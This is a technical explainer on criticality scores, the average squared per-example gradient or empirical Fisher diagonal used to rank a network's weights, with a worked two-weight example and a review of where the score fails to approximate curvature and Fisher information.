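# Gradient-based criticality scores: ranking a neural network's weights by average squared gradient

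## What a criticality score is

A criticality score estimates how strongly a chosen behaviour of a neural network depends on a particular weight, so that the weights can be ranked. To compute it, researchers take a set of examples of the behaviour, such as refusals of harmful requests. For each example, they calculate how fast the model's error would change if the weight changed slightly, and square that rate. The score is the average of these squares over the set. Researchers treat the highest-scoring weights as the ones that matter, and then protect, retrain or deliberately damage them.

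The name "criticality score" comes from *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), in which Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto chose which weights of a language model to keep at 16 bits while rounding the rest to 4 bits. Their version also subtracts a score for general ability. The quantity is older than the name and is usually called "the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix". In *Fishers for Free?* (2025), Li, Dangel and colleagues describe the Fisher diagonal as a frequently used measure of how sensitive a model is to each of its parameters.

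### Weights, losses and gradients

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the codes for the words of a prompt. It multiplies them by other numbers, called weights or parameters, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions, and repeats this over many layers to produce an answer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that appears often in this literature, has about eight billion weights.

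A language model outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The loss measures how badly the model did on one example. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the desired output. A probability close to 1 gives a loss close to 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

If one weight changes by a tiny amount while everything else stays fixed, the loss on the example rises or falls a little. The gradient for that weight is the change in the loss divided by the change in the weight. If the gradient is 2, raising the weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002. If the gradient is −2, the same change lowers the loss by about 0.002. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes a landscape in which each position is a choice of weights and the height is the loss. The gradient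 is the slope at the current position, and training moves downhill until the ground is flat.

Training follows the slope of the average loss over many examples, so at the end of training that average slope is close to zero. The slope on any single example, called the per-example gradient, can still be steep, because one example may pull a weight up while another pulls it down just as hard.

Gradients also take little computation. A forward pass runs the example through the network and computes the loss. A backward pass then applies the chain rule of calculus, working back from the loss through the layers, to compute the gradient for every weight at once.

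### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test directly checks whether a behaviour depends on particular weights. Researchers add noise to those weights, overwrite them or set them to zero, then run the model again and measure the behaviour. They also need a control, normally the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen weights, because any damage of that size might affect the behaviour.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* on theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes. They took the weights with the highest squared-gradient scores on theory-of-mind questions, left out those that also scored high on ordinary text, and replaced the rest with the average of the other weights in the same matrix. Changing as little as 0.001% of the parameters hurt performance on the questions in most of the models they tried, while random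 changes did not. They reported the setting that did the most damage in each model, so the drops are worst cases.

*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to define "critical", calling a parameter more safety-critical if intervening on it has a larger impact on the model's safety. This definition is useful because it defines criticality by the effect of changing the weight and leaves open whether any particular formula can predict that effect.

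A formula is useful because testing eight billion weights one by one takes too much compute. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains that an intervention requires a separate forward pass for every component under study, whereas a single backward pass covers all components but may miss the ones that causally matter. Researchers therefore usually use gradients to select a small set of weights and the perturbation test to check the selection.

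### The definition

Take N examples of the behaviour and write L for the loss on one example. The criticality score of a weight w is

I(w) = (1/N) × the sum over the N examples of (dL/dw)²

where dL/dw is the per-example gradient. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, use this same formula, and they point out that the score does not depend on the magnitude of the weight. Nothing in it refers to whether w is large, small or zero, except through the effect that w has on the gradients.

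The score is never negative, and it is zero only if the gradient is zero on every example in the dataset. Its scale is arbitrary, since doubling the loss multiplies every score by four without changing the ranking. The score depends on the dataset and the loss as well as the weight, so the same weight can rank near the top for refusals and near the bottom for arithmetic.

*Less is MoE* (2026), a paper on trimming language models, interprets the score as a measure of how much the effect of a small change in w varies across the data. If w moves by a small amount δ, the loss on each example changes by roughly the gradient times δ. The average squared change is therefore roughly δ² × I(w), which equals the variance only when the changes average out to zero.

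The gradients must be squared before they are averaged. If the average gradient were squared instead, examples that pull the weight up would cancel examples that pull it down. For a fully trained model, the cancellation would be nearly complete on data like the training data, because training stops when the average gradient is close to zero. Every weight would then score close to zero, and the ranking would be mostly noise. Squaring first removes the signs, so opposite pulls add up. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so when the average gradient is close to zero, the score is approximately the variance.

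*On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers* (2025) calls the two orders "square-then-average" and "average-then-square". Adam, the most common training algorithm, averages the gradients over each batch of examples before squaring when it sets its step sizes. Squaring first requires a separate gradient for each example, which standard software does not make easy to get. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, run their 1,000 examples through the model one at a time. In *FIRM* (2026), a method for making language models forget material, each example is a text sequence of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). FIRM averages the loss over the tokens in each sequence, squares the gradient of that average, and then averages the squares over sequences.

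Taking absolute values would also stop the cancellation, but squaring gives extra influence to the few examples with large gradients. It also connects the score to Fisher information, a statistical measure of how strongly a model's predictions respond to a parameter.

### A model with two weights

A model with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two weights, w1 and w2, illustrates all of this and is small enough to work out by hand. It predicts "yes" with probability sigmoid(w1·x1 + w2·x2). The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability; it is 0.5 at z = 0 and approaches 1 as z grows.

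There are eight examples. Four have x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the right answer is yes for three of them and no for one. The other four have x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, and the right answer is yes for two of them and no for two.

Each example involves only one of the weights, so we can fit them separately. In the first group, 3/4 of the examples are yes, so the best prediction is yes with probability 3/4. Solving sigmoid(w1) = 3/4 gives w1 = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. For the second group, the best prediction is 1/2, which gives w2 = 0.

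For this kind of model the per-example gradient has a simple form, which *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* derives step by step: the predicted probability minus the label (1 for yes, 0 for no), times the input. At the best fit the gradients are these:

| Examples | Predicted probability of yes | Gradient for w1 | Gradient for w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, answer yes (three) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
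| x1 = 1, answer no (one) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| x2 = 1, answer yes (two) | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| x2 = 1, answer no (two) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Both columns average to zero over the eight examples, as they must at the best fit. Average-then-square would therefore score both weights at exactly 0. With the squares taken first:

I(w1) = (3 × 0.25² + 0.75²) / 8 = 0.75 / 8 ≈ 0.094

I(w2) = (4 × 0.50²) / 8 = 1 / 8 = 0.125

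The one "no" example in the first group accounts for three quarters of w1's score. The scores also depend on the choice of data. Using only the first four examples would double w1's score to 0.188 and reduce w2's to 0.

On the full set, w2 ranks first, even though deleting it changes no predictions. Deleting a weight means setting it to zero, and w2 is already zero. Deleting w1, which ranks lower, changes every prediction of 0.75 to 0.50 and raises the average loss from 0.628 to 0.693, the loss of a model that has learned nothing.

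The arithmetic is correct, and the problem is not limited to toy examples. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) warns that gradient-based methods may overemphasize parameters with large gradients but negligible size. In *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026), pruning (shrinking a network by deleting weights) with the Fisher criterion alone did worse in three of four cases than deleting the smallest weights. A score that directly measured how much a network needs each weight should not do worse than a method that uses no data.

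### Weights, neurons and inputs

Much of the better-known work on explaining neural networks scores something other than weights. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort these methods by whether they attribute an output to features of the input, examples in the training data, or components inside the model. The techniques overlap heavily, and one can take gradients with respect to inputs as easily as with respect to weights, but the results can be quite different.

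In the toy model, the gradient of the loss with respect to an input is the prediction error times the weight on that input, whereas the gradient with respect to a weight is the error times the input. Squaring the input gradients and averaging them over the same eight examples gives 0.264 for x1 and exactly 0 for x2, because w2 is zero. By this score, the second half of the model is irrelevant, even though w2 ranks first when the weights are scored.

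A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a particular input. Unlike a weight, it is recomputed for each input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that activation-based methods describe the intermediate results of a computation, while the parameters and nonlinear functions perform it. They also note that a network appears not to use all its parameters on every input. For instance, when a neuron outputs zero, the weights that multiply that output have no effect. Similarly, in the toy model, w2 has no effect when x2 is 0, and its gradient is also 0.

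To score larger units, Salim and colleagues sum the scores of all the weights in an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text) or in one channel of a layer, then rank the sums. Each sum reflects what would happen if the structure's weights changed, rather than how active the structure is.

### What people do with the ranking

Most uses of the ranking protect high-scored weights. Al Hakim and colleagues leave the top-scored weights unrounded. Yang and colleagues correct facts stored in a language model, and they penalize changes to high-scored weights so that the edits fall on other weights. When engineers merge several models by averaging their weights, they can give each model more influence over the weights on which it scores high. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) justifies this on the ground that small changes to such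 weights strongly affect predictions. Others deliberately change the top-scored weights. Qi and colleagues do both, using a related score (the gradient of a safety rating times the spread of the weights' values). They retrain only the top-ranked weights to make an unsafe model safer, and freeze them when teaching a safe model something new.

Protecting a weight, deleting it and retraining it are different operations, and a ranking that works for one may not work for the others. All these uses rely on a slope measured at the current weights to infer which weights the behaviour depends on. In the toy model, that inference fails for the top-scored weight when the test is deleting it. We therefore need to know when a high score means that the behaviour depends on the weight.

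## Squared gradients, Fisher information and curvature

The usual justification for the score is that it estimates curvature with little compute. Curvature here means how sharply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its current value. When a trained model is at a minimum of the loss, changing some weights raises the loss much more steeply than changing others. On this view, the model's behaviour depends most on the weights with high curvature.

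Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The loss captures the behaviour, so a rise in the loss means that the behaviour has got worse.
2. The model sits near a minimum of that loss, so the average slope is zero.
3. The curvature of the loss is close to the Fisher information, and the Fisher information is close to the empirical Fisher, which is the criticality score.
4. Interactions between weights are small enough to ignore.
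5. Whatever changes the weights changes them all by a similar amount.

If all five premises hold, changing a weight harms the behaviour in proportion to its score. Calculus is enough to test premises 2 and 3, and both hold only under stricter conditions than people who use the score usually state.

### Where each premise enters

Take a single weight w and write L for the average loss. For a small change δ, a Taylor expansion gives

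L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ + ½·h·δ²

where g is the slope of the average loss and h is its second derivative, the rate at which the slope itself changes. With many weights, each moving by its own δᵢ, the change in the loss is approximately

Σ gᵢ·δᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ·δᵢ·δⱼ

The second sum runs over all pairs of weights. The numbers hᵢⱼ form a table called the Hessian. Each diagonal entry hᵢᵢ describes the curvature along one weight, and each other entry describes how two weights interact. For Llama 3.1 8B the table would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes it in full.

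A zero average slope (premise 2) removes the first sum in this expression, and ignoring interactions (premise 4) removes the terms of the second sum where i ≠ j. Premise 3 replaces each remaining hᵢᵢ with the score I(wᵢ), and equal-sized changes (premise 5) make δ the same for all weights. The predicted rise in the loss from changing w is then ½·δ²·I(w), which premise 1 relates to the network's behaviour.

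Most of this reasoning dates from 1989, when Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to shrink a network that read handwritten digits. They defined a weight's importance as the increase in loss caused by deleting it. Testing the weights one at a time was too laborious, so they predicted the increase with a Taylor expansion. They simplified the expansion by assuming that training had converged (the "extremal" approximation), that interactions between weights did not matter (the "diagonal" approximation), and that terms beyond the second order could be ignored (the "quadratic" approximation).

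Their network had 2,578 adjustable weights. The predicted loss agreed well with the actual loss until they had deleted about 800 weights (30%). After that the two diverged, which they attributed to interactions between the deleted weights and to higher-order terms. This is good evidence for the expansion, but the conditions were favourable, because they had trained the network to convergence on the same loss they were predicting. They also didn't need premise 3, because they computed the diagonal second derivatives directly, with a backward pass that took about as much computation as the gradient.

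Squared gradients were introduced as a substitute for second derivatives. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) used the diagonal of the Fisher information to decide which weights to hold in place while a network learned a new task. It chose the Fisher because this matrix is equivalent to the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, requires only first derivatives, and never implies negative curvature. Later work often leaves out the condition that the network be near a minimum.

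### How close the model is to a minimum

Training brings a model towards a minimum of its training loss. The score uses a different loss, averaged over perhaps a few hundred examples of one behaviour, and the trained weights may not minimize it. For example, if the behaviour is refusal and the recorded refusals come from human writers whose phrasing the model assigns low probability, the gradient for a given weight can have the same sign on many examples, so the average gradient is not zero.

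At its best fit, the two-weight model has w1 = 1.10 and predicts "yes" with probability 0.75 for the first group of examples. Suppose that training on other data then pushes w1 up to 3. The model now predicts "yes" for that group with probability 0.95, and the average slope for w1 is 0.101.

Raising w1 by another 0.1 increases the average loss by 0.0102, and the curvature term accounts for only about 0.0001 of that. At the best fit, the same change would have increased the loss by 0.0005. The increase is now about twenty times as large, but the score has risen only from 0.094 to 0.114. Lowering w1 by 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.0100, but the score is the same for both directions.

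The argument holds better for random noise, whose expected harm depends on curvature even away from a minimum. If a change δ is equally likely to go up or down, the slope terms cancel on average, while the curvature term remains because δ² is always positive. In the example, the average of +0.0102 and −0.0100 is about 0.0001, which is the curvature term alone. This cancellation doesn't apply to retraining, because retraining moves weights along the slope rather than at random.

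One can also keep the slope term instead of assuming that it is zero. Singh and Alistarh (2020) examined how to extend *WoodFisher*, their method for deleting weights using an estimate of the inverse Hessian, to include this first-order information. The resulting method is less simple than a single squared-gradient score.

### Fisher information as a change in predictions

The Fisher information of a weight is also an average of squared gradients, but with different outputs. For each input, the outputs y come from the model's own predictions rather than from the dataset:

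F(w) = the average of (d log p(y)/dw)², with y drawn from p

Here p(y) is the probability the model assigns to output y. The quantity measures how much the model's predictions change when w changes.

The standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, p and q, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of log p(y) − log q(y), with y drawn from p. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Let p be the current predictions and q the predictions after w has moved by δ. Then

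log q(y) ≈ log p(y) + s·δ + ½·s′·δ²

where s and s′ are the first and second derivatives of log p(y) with respect to w. Writing E for the average over outputs drawn from p,

KL ≈ −δ·E[s] − ½·δ²·E[s′]

The first term is exactly zero. Since s equals p′/p, averaging it means summing p × (p′/p) = p′ over all outputs. That sum is the derivative of the total probability, which is always 1. For the second term, s′ equals p″/p − s². The p″/p part averages to zero for the same reason, so E[s′] = −E[s²] = −F(w). The result is

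KL ≈ ½·F(w)·δ²

For many weights, the expansion becomes ½·δᵀFδ, where δ is the list of changes to the weights and F is a matrix containing the average of sᵢ·sⱼ for each pair of weights. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) uses this expansion to connect distances between weights with distances between predictions.

The derivation doesn't assume that the model is at a minimum, because the first-order term vanishes at any setting of the weights. For instance, raising w1 from 3 to 3.1 moves the predicted probability from 0.953 to 0.957. The KL divergence, averaged over all eight examples, is 0.00011, which matches the formula. The true Fisher information therefore supports, without premise 2, the conclusion that small changes to a high-scoring weight alter the model's predictions more than equal changes to a low-scoring one.

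This argument does not apply to most uses of the score, because they compute the empirical Fisher. *Less is MoE*, for example, starts with the KL expansion but then replaces the model's own outputs with the recorded answers. The averages of s and p″/p are then no longer guaranteed to be zero, so the last two steps of the derivation fail.

### From curvature to the Fisher

Premise 3 contains two approximations, and they can fail separately. The one from the Hessian to the Fisher has better support.

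Let z be the raw output of the network, before the sigmoid (or its many-way version, the softmax) turns it into a probability. The loss depends on w through z, and applying the chain rule twice gives

d²L/dw² = L″(z)·(dz/dw)² + L′(z)·d²z/dw²

With a sigmoid and the usual log loss, averaging the first part over the inputs gives exactly the Fisher information. In this case L″(z) equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of yes. This does not depend on the label, so the result is the same whether the outputs come from the dataset or from the model. Martens proves the same for a wide class of losses, including the softmax loss used to train language models.

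In the second part, the remainder, L′(z) is the prediction error, p minus the label, and d²z/dw² measures how curved the network's raw output is as a function of the weight w. The remainder is small if the errors are small, if they cancel across examples, or if the raw output is nearly linear in w. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, prove a bound of this kind, under which the gap between the Hessian and the Fisher shrinks as the errors do and disappears if the model fits the data perfectly.

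In the two-weight model, z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 is linear in the weights, so the Hessian and the Fisher agree at every setting of the weights. They aren't guaranteed to agree in a language model, whose outputs are not linear in its weights. A language model's errors on ordinary text also never shrink to zero, because the next word is often unpredictable, so using the Fisher to approximate the Hessian relies on those errors cancelling.

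Martens speculates that losing the remainder may even be an advantage. The remainder's sign can flip over short distances, so it may poorly predict what happens when a weight moves further.

Checking a Fisher-based approximation directly against the Hessian requires a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) made this comparison on a two-layer network trained on 500 synthetic clusters of points. The approximation recovered the structure of the Hessian, and computing the diagonal explicitly improved the fit. This shows that the approximation can work in a small classifier. The paper then applied the method to four language models, where its accuracy remains untested.

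### From the Fisher to the empirical Fisher

The Hessian and the Fisher are averages of the same second derivatives under different outputs, as *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) sets out. The empirical Fisher combines the squared gradients of one with the recorded outputs of the other:

| Quantity | What one averages | Source of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian | Second derivatives of the loss | The dataset |
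| Fisher information | Second derivatives of the loss, or squared gradients (both give the same average) | The model's predictions |
| Empirical Fisher | Squared gradients | The dataset |

If a model making a yes-or-no prediction gives the recorded answer probability q, the example contributes (1 − q)²(dz/dw)² to the empirical Fisher and q(1 − q)(dz/dw)² to the true Fisher, where z is the logit and w is the weight. The empirical contribution is therefore (1 − q)/q times the true one. It is 99 times smaller than the true contribution when q is 0.99, and 19 times as large when q is 0.05.

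These errors cancel when answers turn up as often as the model predicts. In the two-weight model at its best fit, each of the three "yes" examples contributes a third of what it should, and the single "no" example contributes three times what it should. Across the four examples the total is exactly right. Moving w1 destroys the balance:

| Value of w1 | Predicted probability of yes | Hessian and true Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
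|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.098 | 0.209 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1.10 (best fit) | 0.75 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.023 | 0.114 |

At w1 = 3 the empirical Fisher is five times the true Fisher. The true Fisher is low because the model gives "yes" a probability so close to 1 that changing w1 further hardly affects its predictions. But one example is recorded as "no", and it supplies 99% of the empirical score. The two match at w1 = 0 only because the model happens to predict exactly one half there, a case that Kunstner and colleagues also point out.

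Kunstner and colleagues require two conditions for the empirical Fisher, the true Fisher and the Hessian to match reliably. Some setting of the weights must reproduce the true probabilities of the outputs given the inputs, and there must be enough data, relative to the size of the model, for training to find that setting. At the resulting minimum, all three converge to the same values as the number of examples grows.

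Recent papers differ in how much importance they give to the gap between the two averages. *Complete-SVD* (2026), on compressing language models, calls the recorded label a logical choice because it matters most for the loss. That is a reason to care about the label, but it doesn't imply that the two averages are close. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) warns that they can differ significantly early in training, or when the model is poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often it is right. For criticality scores, the relevant calibration is on the target data, and a model that is well calibrated on ordinary text can be badly calibrated on refusals it didn't write.

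### The objections of Martens and Kunstner

Both critiques come from research on training algorithms that divide the gradient by an estimate of curvature to take long steps where the loss is flat and short ones where it is steep.

Martens gives an example with one weight θ and one data point, where the loss is ½θ². The curvature and the true Fisher are both 1 everywhere. The gradient is θ, so the empirical Fisher is θ², which is a hundred times too large at θ = 10 and zero at the minimum. Dividing the gradient by the empirical Fisher gives a step proportional to 1/θ, which grows without limit as θ approaches the minimum, so the algorithm cannot converge unless the step size keeps shrinking. With the true Fisher, it converges quickly for any fixed step size between 0 and 2.

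The same example is equally awkward for using the empirical Fisher to measure importance. At the minimum, where premise 2 holds perfectly, the empirical Fisher gives the model's only weight a score of zero.

Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher fails to approximate the Hessian at a minimum whenever a model can fit every training example exactly. For a model with output z trained on squared error, each example contributes its squared error times (dz/dw)² to the empirical Fisher for a weight w, and (dz/dw)² to the true Fisher. As the errors vanish, the empirical Fisher goes to zero while the Hessian approaches the true Fisher. Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, so being at a minimum can make the approximation worse.

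Their other counterexample concerns models that cannot represent the data correctly. They fitted logistic regression, the same type of model as in the two-weight example, to 1,000 points from two clouds. Logistic regression implicitly assumes that the clouds have the same shape. When the shapes matched, the empirical Fisher was a good approximation at the minimum. When the clouds differed in spread or tilt, it gave the wrong curvature even at the exact minimum, and more data would not have corrected it. The mismatch could not have been detected from accuracy, since the mismatched models classified at least 85% of points correctly, against 73% for the matched one.

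They also ran training algorithms on three standard datasets. The empirical Fisher worked well on one. On another, its steps went in the right direction but were badly sized, and on the third, some of its steps went almost opposite to those based on the true Fisher.

A bad training step soon becomes visible because the loss stops falling, but a wrong measurement may go unnoticed. Kunstner and colleagues worry more about researchers who use the empirical Fisher to study the properties of networks, since its flaws could lead them to false conclusions. Ranking weights by criticality is one such use. Kunstner and colleagues recommend the true Fisher in virtually all cases, and point out that drawing a single output from the model for each example gives an estimate of it with the same amount of computation.

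### Whether a ranking needs less accuracy

Defenders can reply that a ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if every score were five times too high. An optimizer, by contrast, divides by the estimate, so an entry that is wrongly close to zero produces a very large step.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the objections to the empirical Fisher in optimization, but note that it remains popular for measuring importance because it takes less computation. They replaced it with a cruder quantity, the running average of squared gradients that the Adam training algorithm already keeps. Across six settings the cruder version performed about as well, and both beat methods that didn't use the Fisher. This suggests that a rough score is good enough for many uses. But some of the competing methods were weak (the one for pruning deleted weights at random), and both Fisher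 scores were empirical, so the results are little evidence about the gap between the empirical and the true Fisher.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) compared the two versions of the Fisher as curvature corrections when ranking training sentences by their influence on a language model's grammar. On a sample of 500,000 sentences, they gave almost identical rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.998 and a 97% overlap among the top 60,000. The result is encouraging, but it concerns sentences rather than weights. Every sentence passed through the same curvature correction, so errors in the correction could only change their order to a limited extent, whereas a criticality ranking sorts the Fisher entries themselves. The sentences also came from the model's training corpus, where its predictions should fit best.

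The reply works only if the error is similar for all weights, and the two-weight model shows why it might not be. Weight w2 scores 0.125 under either version of the Fisher, whatever the value of w1. When w1 is −1, w1 scores 0.098 under the true Fisher and ranks below w2, but it scores 0.209 under the empirical Fisher and ranks above w2. The empirical Fisher distorts only w1's score, because only the examples that use w1 contradict the model's predictions.

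A large network would probably show the same bias towards weights that are active on examples the model gets wrong. If the target data include both behaviour the model has mastered and behaviour it has not, the top-ranked weights may reflect the unmastered behaviour more. A ranking therefore requires less accuracy than an optimizer does, but its errors must still not favour particular weights.

### What remains without curvature

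A weaker reading treats the score as the mean squared sensitivity of the loss to the weight, and it needs neither premise 2 nor premise 3. As stated with the definition, a small change δ in the weight produces an average squared change in the loss of about δ² × I(w). This holds at any setting of the weights and for any dataset, however badly the model fits it.

Several papers distinguish the average squared gradient from the Fisher information and the Hessian. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) states that the empirical Fisher is not exactly the Fisher or the Hessian, and describes each entry as how strongly the loss responds locally to a parameter. *Less is MoE* starts from the KL expansion but concedes in an appendix that its score is best understood as a squared gradient. It leaves a comparison with the diagonal of the Hessian to future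 work, because computing that diagonal for a model with 14 billion parameters would require several times as much computation. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the name "empirical Fisher" may be a "fateful historical misnomer" for an average of squared gradients. They think it may work in practice because it measures how noisy the gradients are, rather than curvature.

On the weaker reading, the score indicates how much the losses on individual examples change when a weight changes, but not whether the loss gets worse overall. At the best fit of the two-weight model, for example, raising w1 by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.025 on each "yes" example and raises it by about 0.075 on the "no" example, but barely changes the average over the dataset. Changes on individual examples may be what a researcher studying refusals wants to measure, since a single failure can matter, but they are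 much less informative about average accuracy.

It also covers only small changes, and the weights behind a behaviour that a model has learned very well can score close to zero. Suppose that all four examples in the first group had the answer yes and that w1 had grown to 10. The model would then predict yes with probability 0.99995, and w1 would score about one billionth. A small change to w1 would barely affect these predictions, but setting it to zero would lower the probability of yes to 0.5 for all four examples.

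## How the score is estimated

To estimate the scores, researchers run an ordinary training loop but never update the weights. They need a trained model, N examples of the behaviour, and an accumulator, which is a list with one entry per weight that starts at zero. The steps are:

1. Run one example through the model and compute the loss on the desired output.
2. Run the backward pass, which gives the gradient for every weight.
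3. Square each gradient and add the square to that weight's entry in the accumulator.
4. Clear the gradients and go on to the next example.
5. After the last example, divide every entry by N.
6. Sort the weights by their entries and take the top of the list.

For Llama 3.1 8B, an accumulator with four bytes per entry takes 32 gigabytes, twice the memory of the 16-bit weights. Estimating the scores took Li and colleagues 2.5 seconds for a small image classifier and about eight hours for a set of eight language models.

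Several of these steps involve choices that can change the ranking.

### Exact, sampled and recorded outputs

Step 1 needs a desired output. Most researchers take it from the dataset, but estimating the true Fisher information requires outputs from the model's own predictions.

The exact method computes a squared gradient for every possible output, multiplies it by the model's probability for that output, and adds the results. In the two-weight model at its best fit, each of the four examples with x1 = 1 contributes 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875. Adding the four contributions and dividing by eight gives w1 a score of 0.094, the same as with the recorded answers. The method needs one backward pass per possible output, which is practical for a classifier with ten classes but not for Llama 3.1, which chooses each token from about 128,000 options.

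Researchers can instead sample one output per example, which takes a single backward pass. The estimate is right on average but noisy. In the two-weight model, w2 always scores 0.125, because its squared gradient is the same for both answers. w1 scores 0.031 if none of its four examples draws the unlikely answer "no", 0.094 if one does and 0.156 if two do. Two or more draw "no" 26% of the time, and w1 then wrongly ranks above w2.

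Another version always uses the model's most likely output. According to *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019), *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* calculated its scores this way, although that paper doesn't state this explicitly. This version needs no random draws, but it leaves out the unlikely outputs, which have the largest gradients. It would give w1 a score of 0.031, a third of the exact value.

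### Squaring a whole batch at once

Step 3 squares each example's gradient separately, which is slow because PyTorch, the most common software for training neural networks, normally returns only the combined gradient of a batch. Many programs therefore square the combined gradient instead. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) reports this shortcut in two popular code libraries and suggests it is probably the most common version in research on continual learning (training a network on one task after another).

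As the two-weight model showed, putting all eight examples into one batch gives both weights a score of exactly zero at the best fit. For smaller batches of b examples drawn at random, the square of the batch's average gradient is, on average,

(variance of the per-example gradients) / b + (average gradient)²

At a minimum of the loss, the second term is zero, so batching divides every score by b and leaves the ranking unchanged apart from noise. Away from a minimum, the second term can dominate, and the batched ranking then mostly reflects average slopes. At w1 = 3, for example, the per-example scores are 0.114 for w1 and 0.125 for w2. With batches of 128, they become 0.0111 and 0.0010, so w1 ranks first with a score eleven times that of w2.

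The shortcut is valid if the outputs are sampled from the model, because the average gradient over the model's own outputs is always zero and the second term disappears. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) estimates the Fisher diagonal this way, multiplying the squared batch gradient by the batch size to restore the scale. However, a single large batch gives only one squared value per weight, with a standard deviation about 1.4 times the score itself, so a usable ranking needs many batches.

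Batching can also favour weights that many examples share. *Ember* (2026) derives this effect for input embeddings, the weights that encode each token. The squared batch gradient has one part proportional to the token's frequency and another proportional to that frequency squared. Only the first part remains if researchers square the gradient at each position separately. Batching adds the second part, which can push the weights for common tokens up the ranking.

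### A comparison of five estimators

Van de Ven tested whether these choices matter in elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method that *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* introduced for holding weights in place during training on a new task. EWC minimizes

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and Fᵢ is its score on the old task. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. EWC keeps the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix and drops the off-diagonal ones. (The paper has a slip here and states the reverse.)

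The benchmarks were Split MNIST, made of handwritten digits, and Split CIFAR-10, made of small photographs. Each has ten classes, which the network learns as five tasks of two classes. The table gives the average accuracy over 30 runs at the best λ for each estimator, with standard errors for Split CIFAR-10.

| Estimator | Split CIFAR-10 (%) | Training time (seconds) | Split MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
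| Exact | 84.9 ± 0.7 | 972 | 99.1 |
| Exact, 500 examples per task | 84.6 ± 0.7 | 668 | 98.9 |
| Sampled | 83.8 ± 0.7 | 817 | 99.1 |
| Empirical | 83.3 ± 0.8 | 817 | 99.1 |
| Batched empirical (128 examples) | 83.4 ± 0.7 | 667 | 99.1 |
| No EWC | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 627 | 85.4 |

(The training times are for Split CIFAR-10.)

Van de Ven concludes that exact computation is substantially better and recommends using fewer examples rather than a cruder estimator. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the largest gap between estimators, 1.6 points, is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs are independent. By comparison, using EWC with even the worst estimator gains about 14 points over not using it.

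On Split MNIST, the batched and exact versions reached nearly the same best accuracy, but the best λ for the batched version was orders of magnitude larger. This would be expected if the software averages gradients over 128 examples before squaring them, because that makes the scores about 128 times too small. Using another paper's λ with a different estimator can therefore make EWC look ineffective.

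The recommendation is also hard to apply to language models. The exact method takes 1,000 backward passes for 500 examples when each task has two classes. It would take 64 million for the same number of examples when there are 128,000 possible tokens, even for a single position in the text.

In practice, the choice for a language model is usually between sampled and recorded outputs. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) compared them and found no clear difference. For an image classifier that learned 200 classes in ten stages, final accuracy was 64.8% with sampled outputs and 64.2% with recorded ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap was −0.2 to 1.4 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, the average scores were 57.6% with sampled outputs and 57.0% with recorded ones. But the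 model also scored 57.0% without EWC, so this benchmark could hardly distinguish good importance scores from bad ones.

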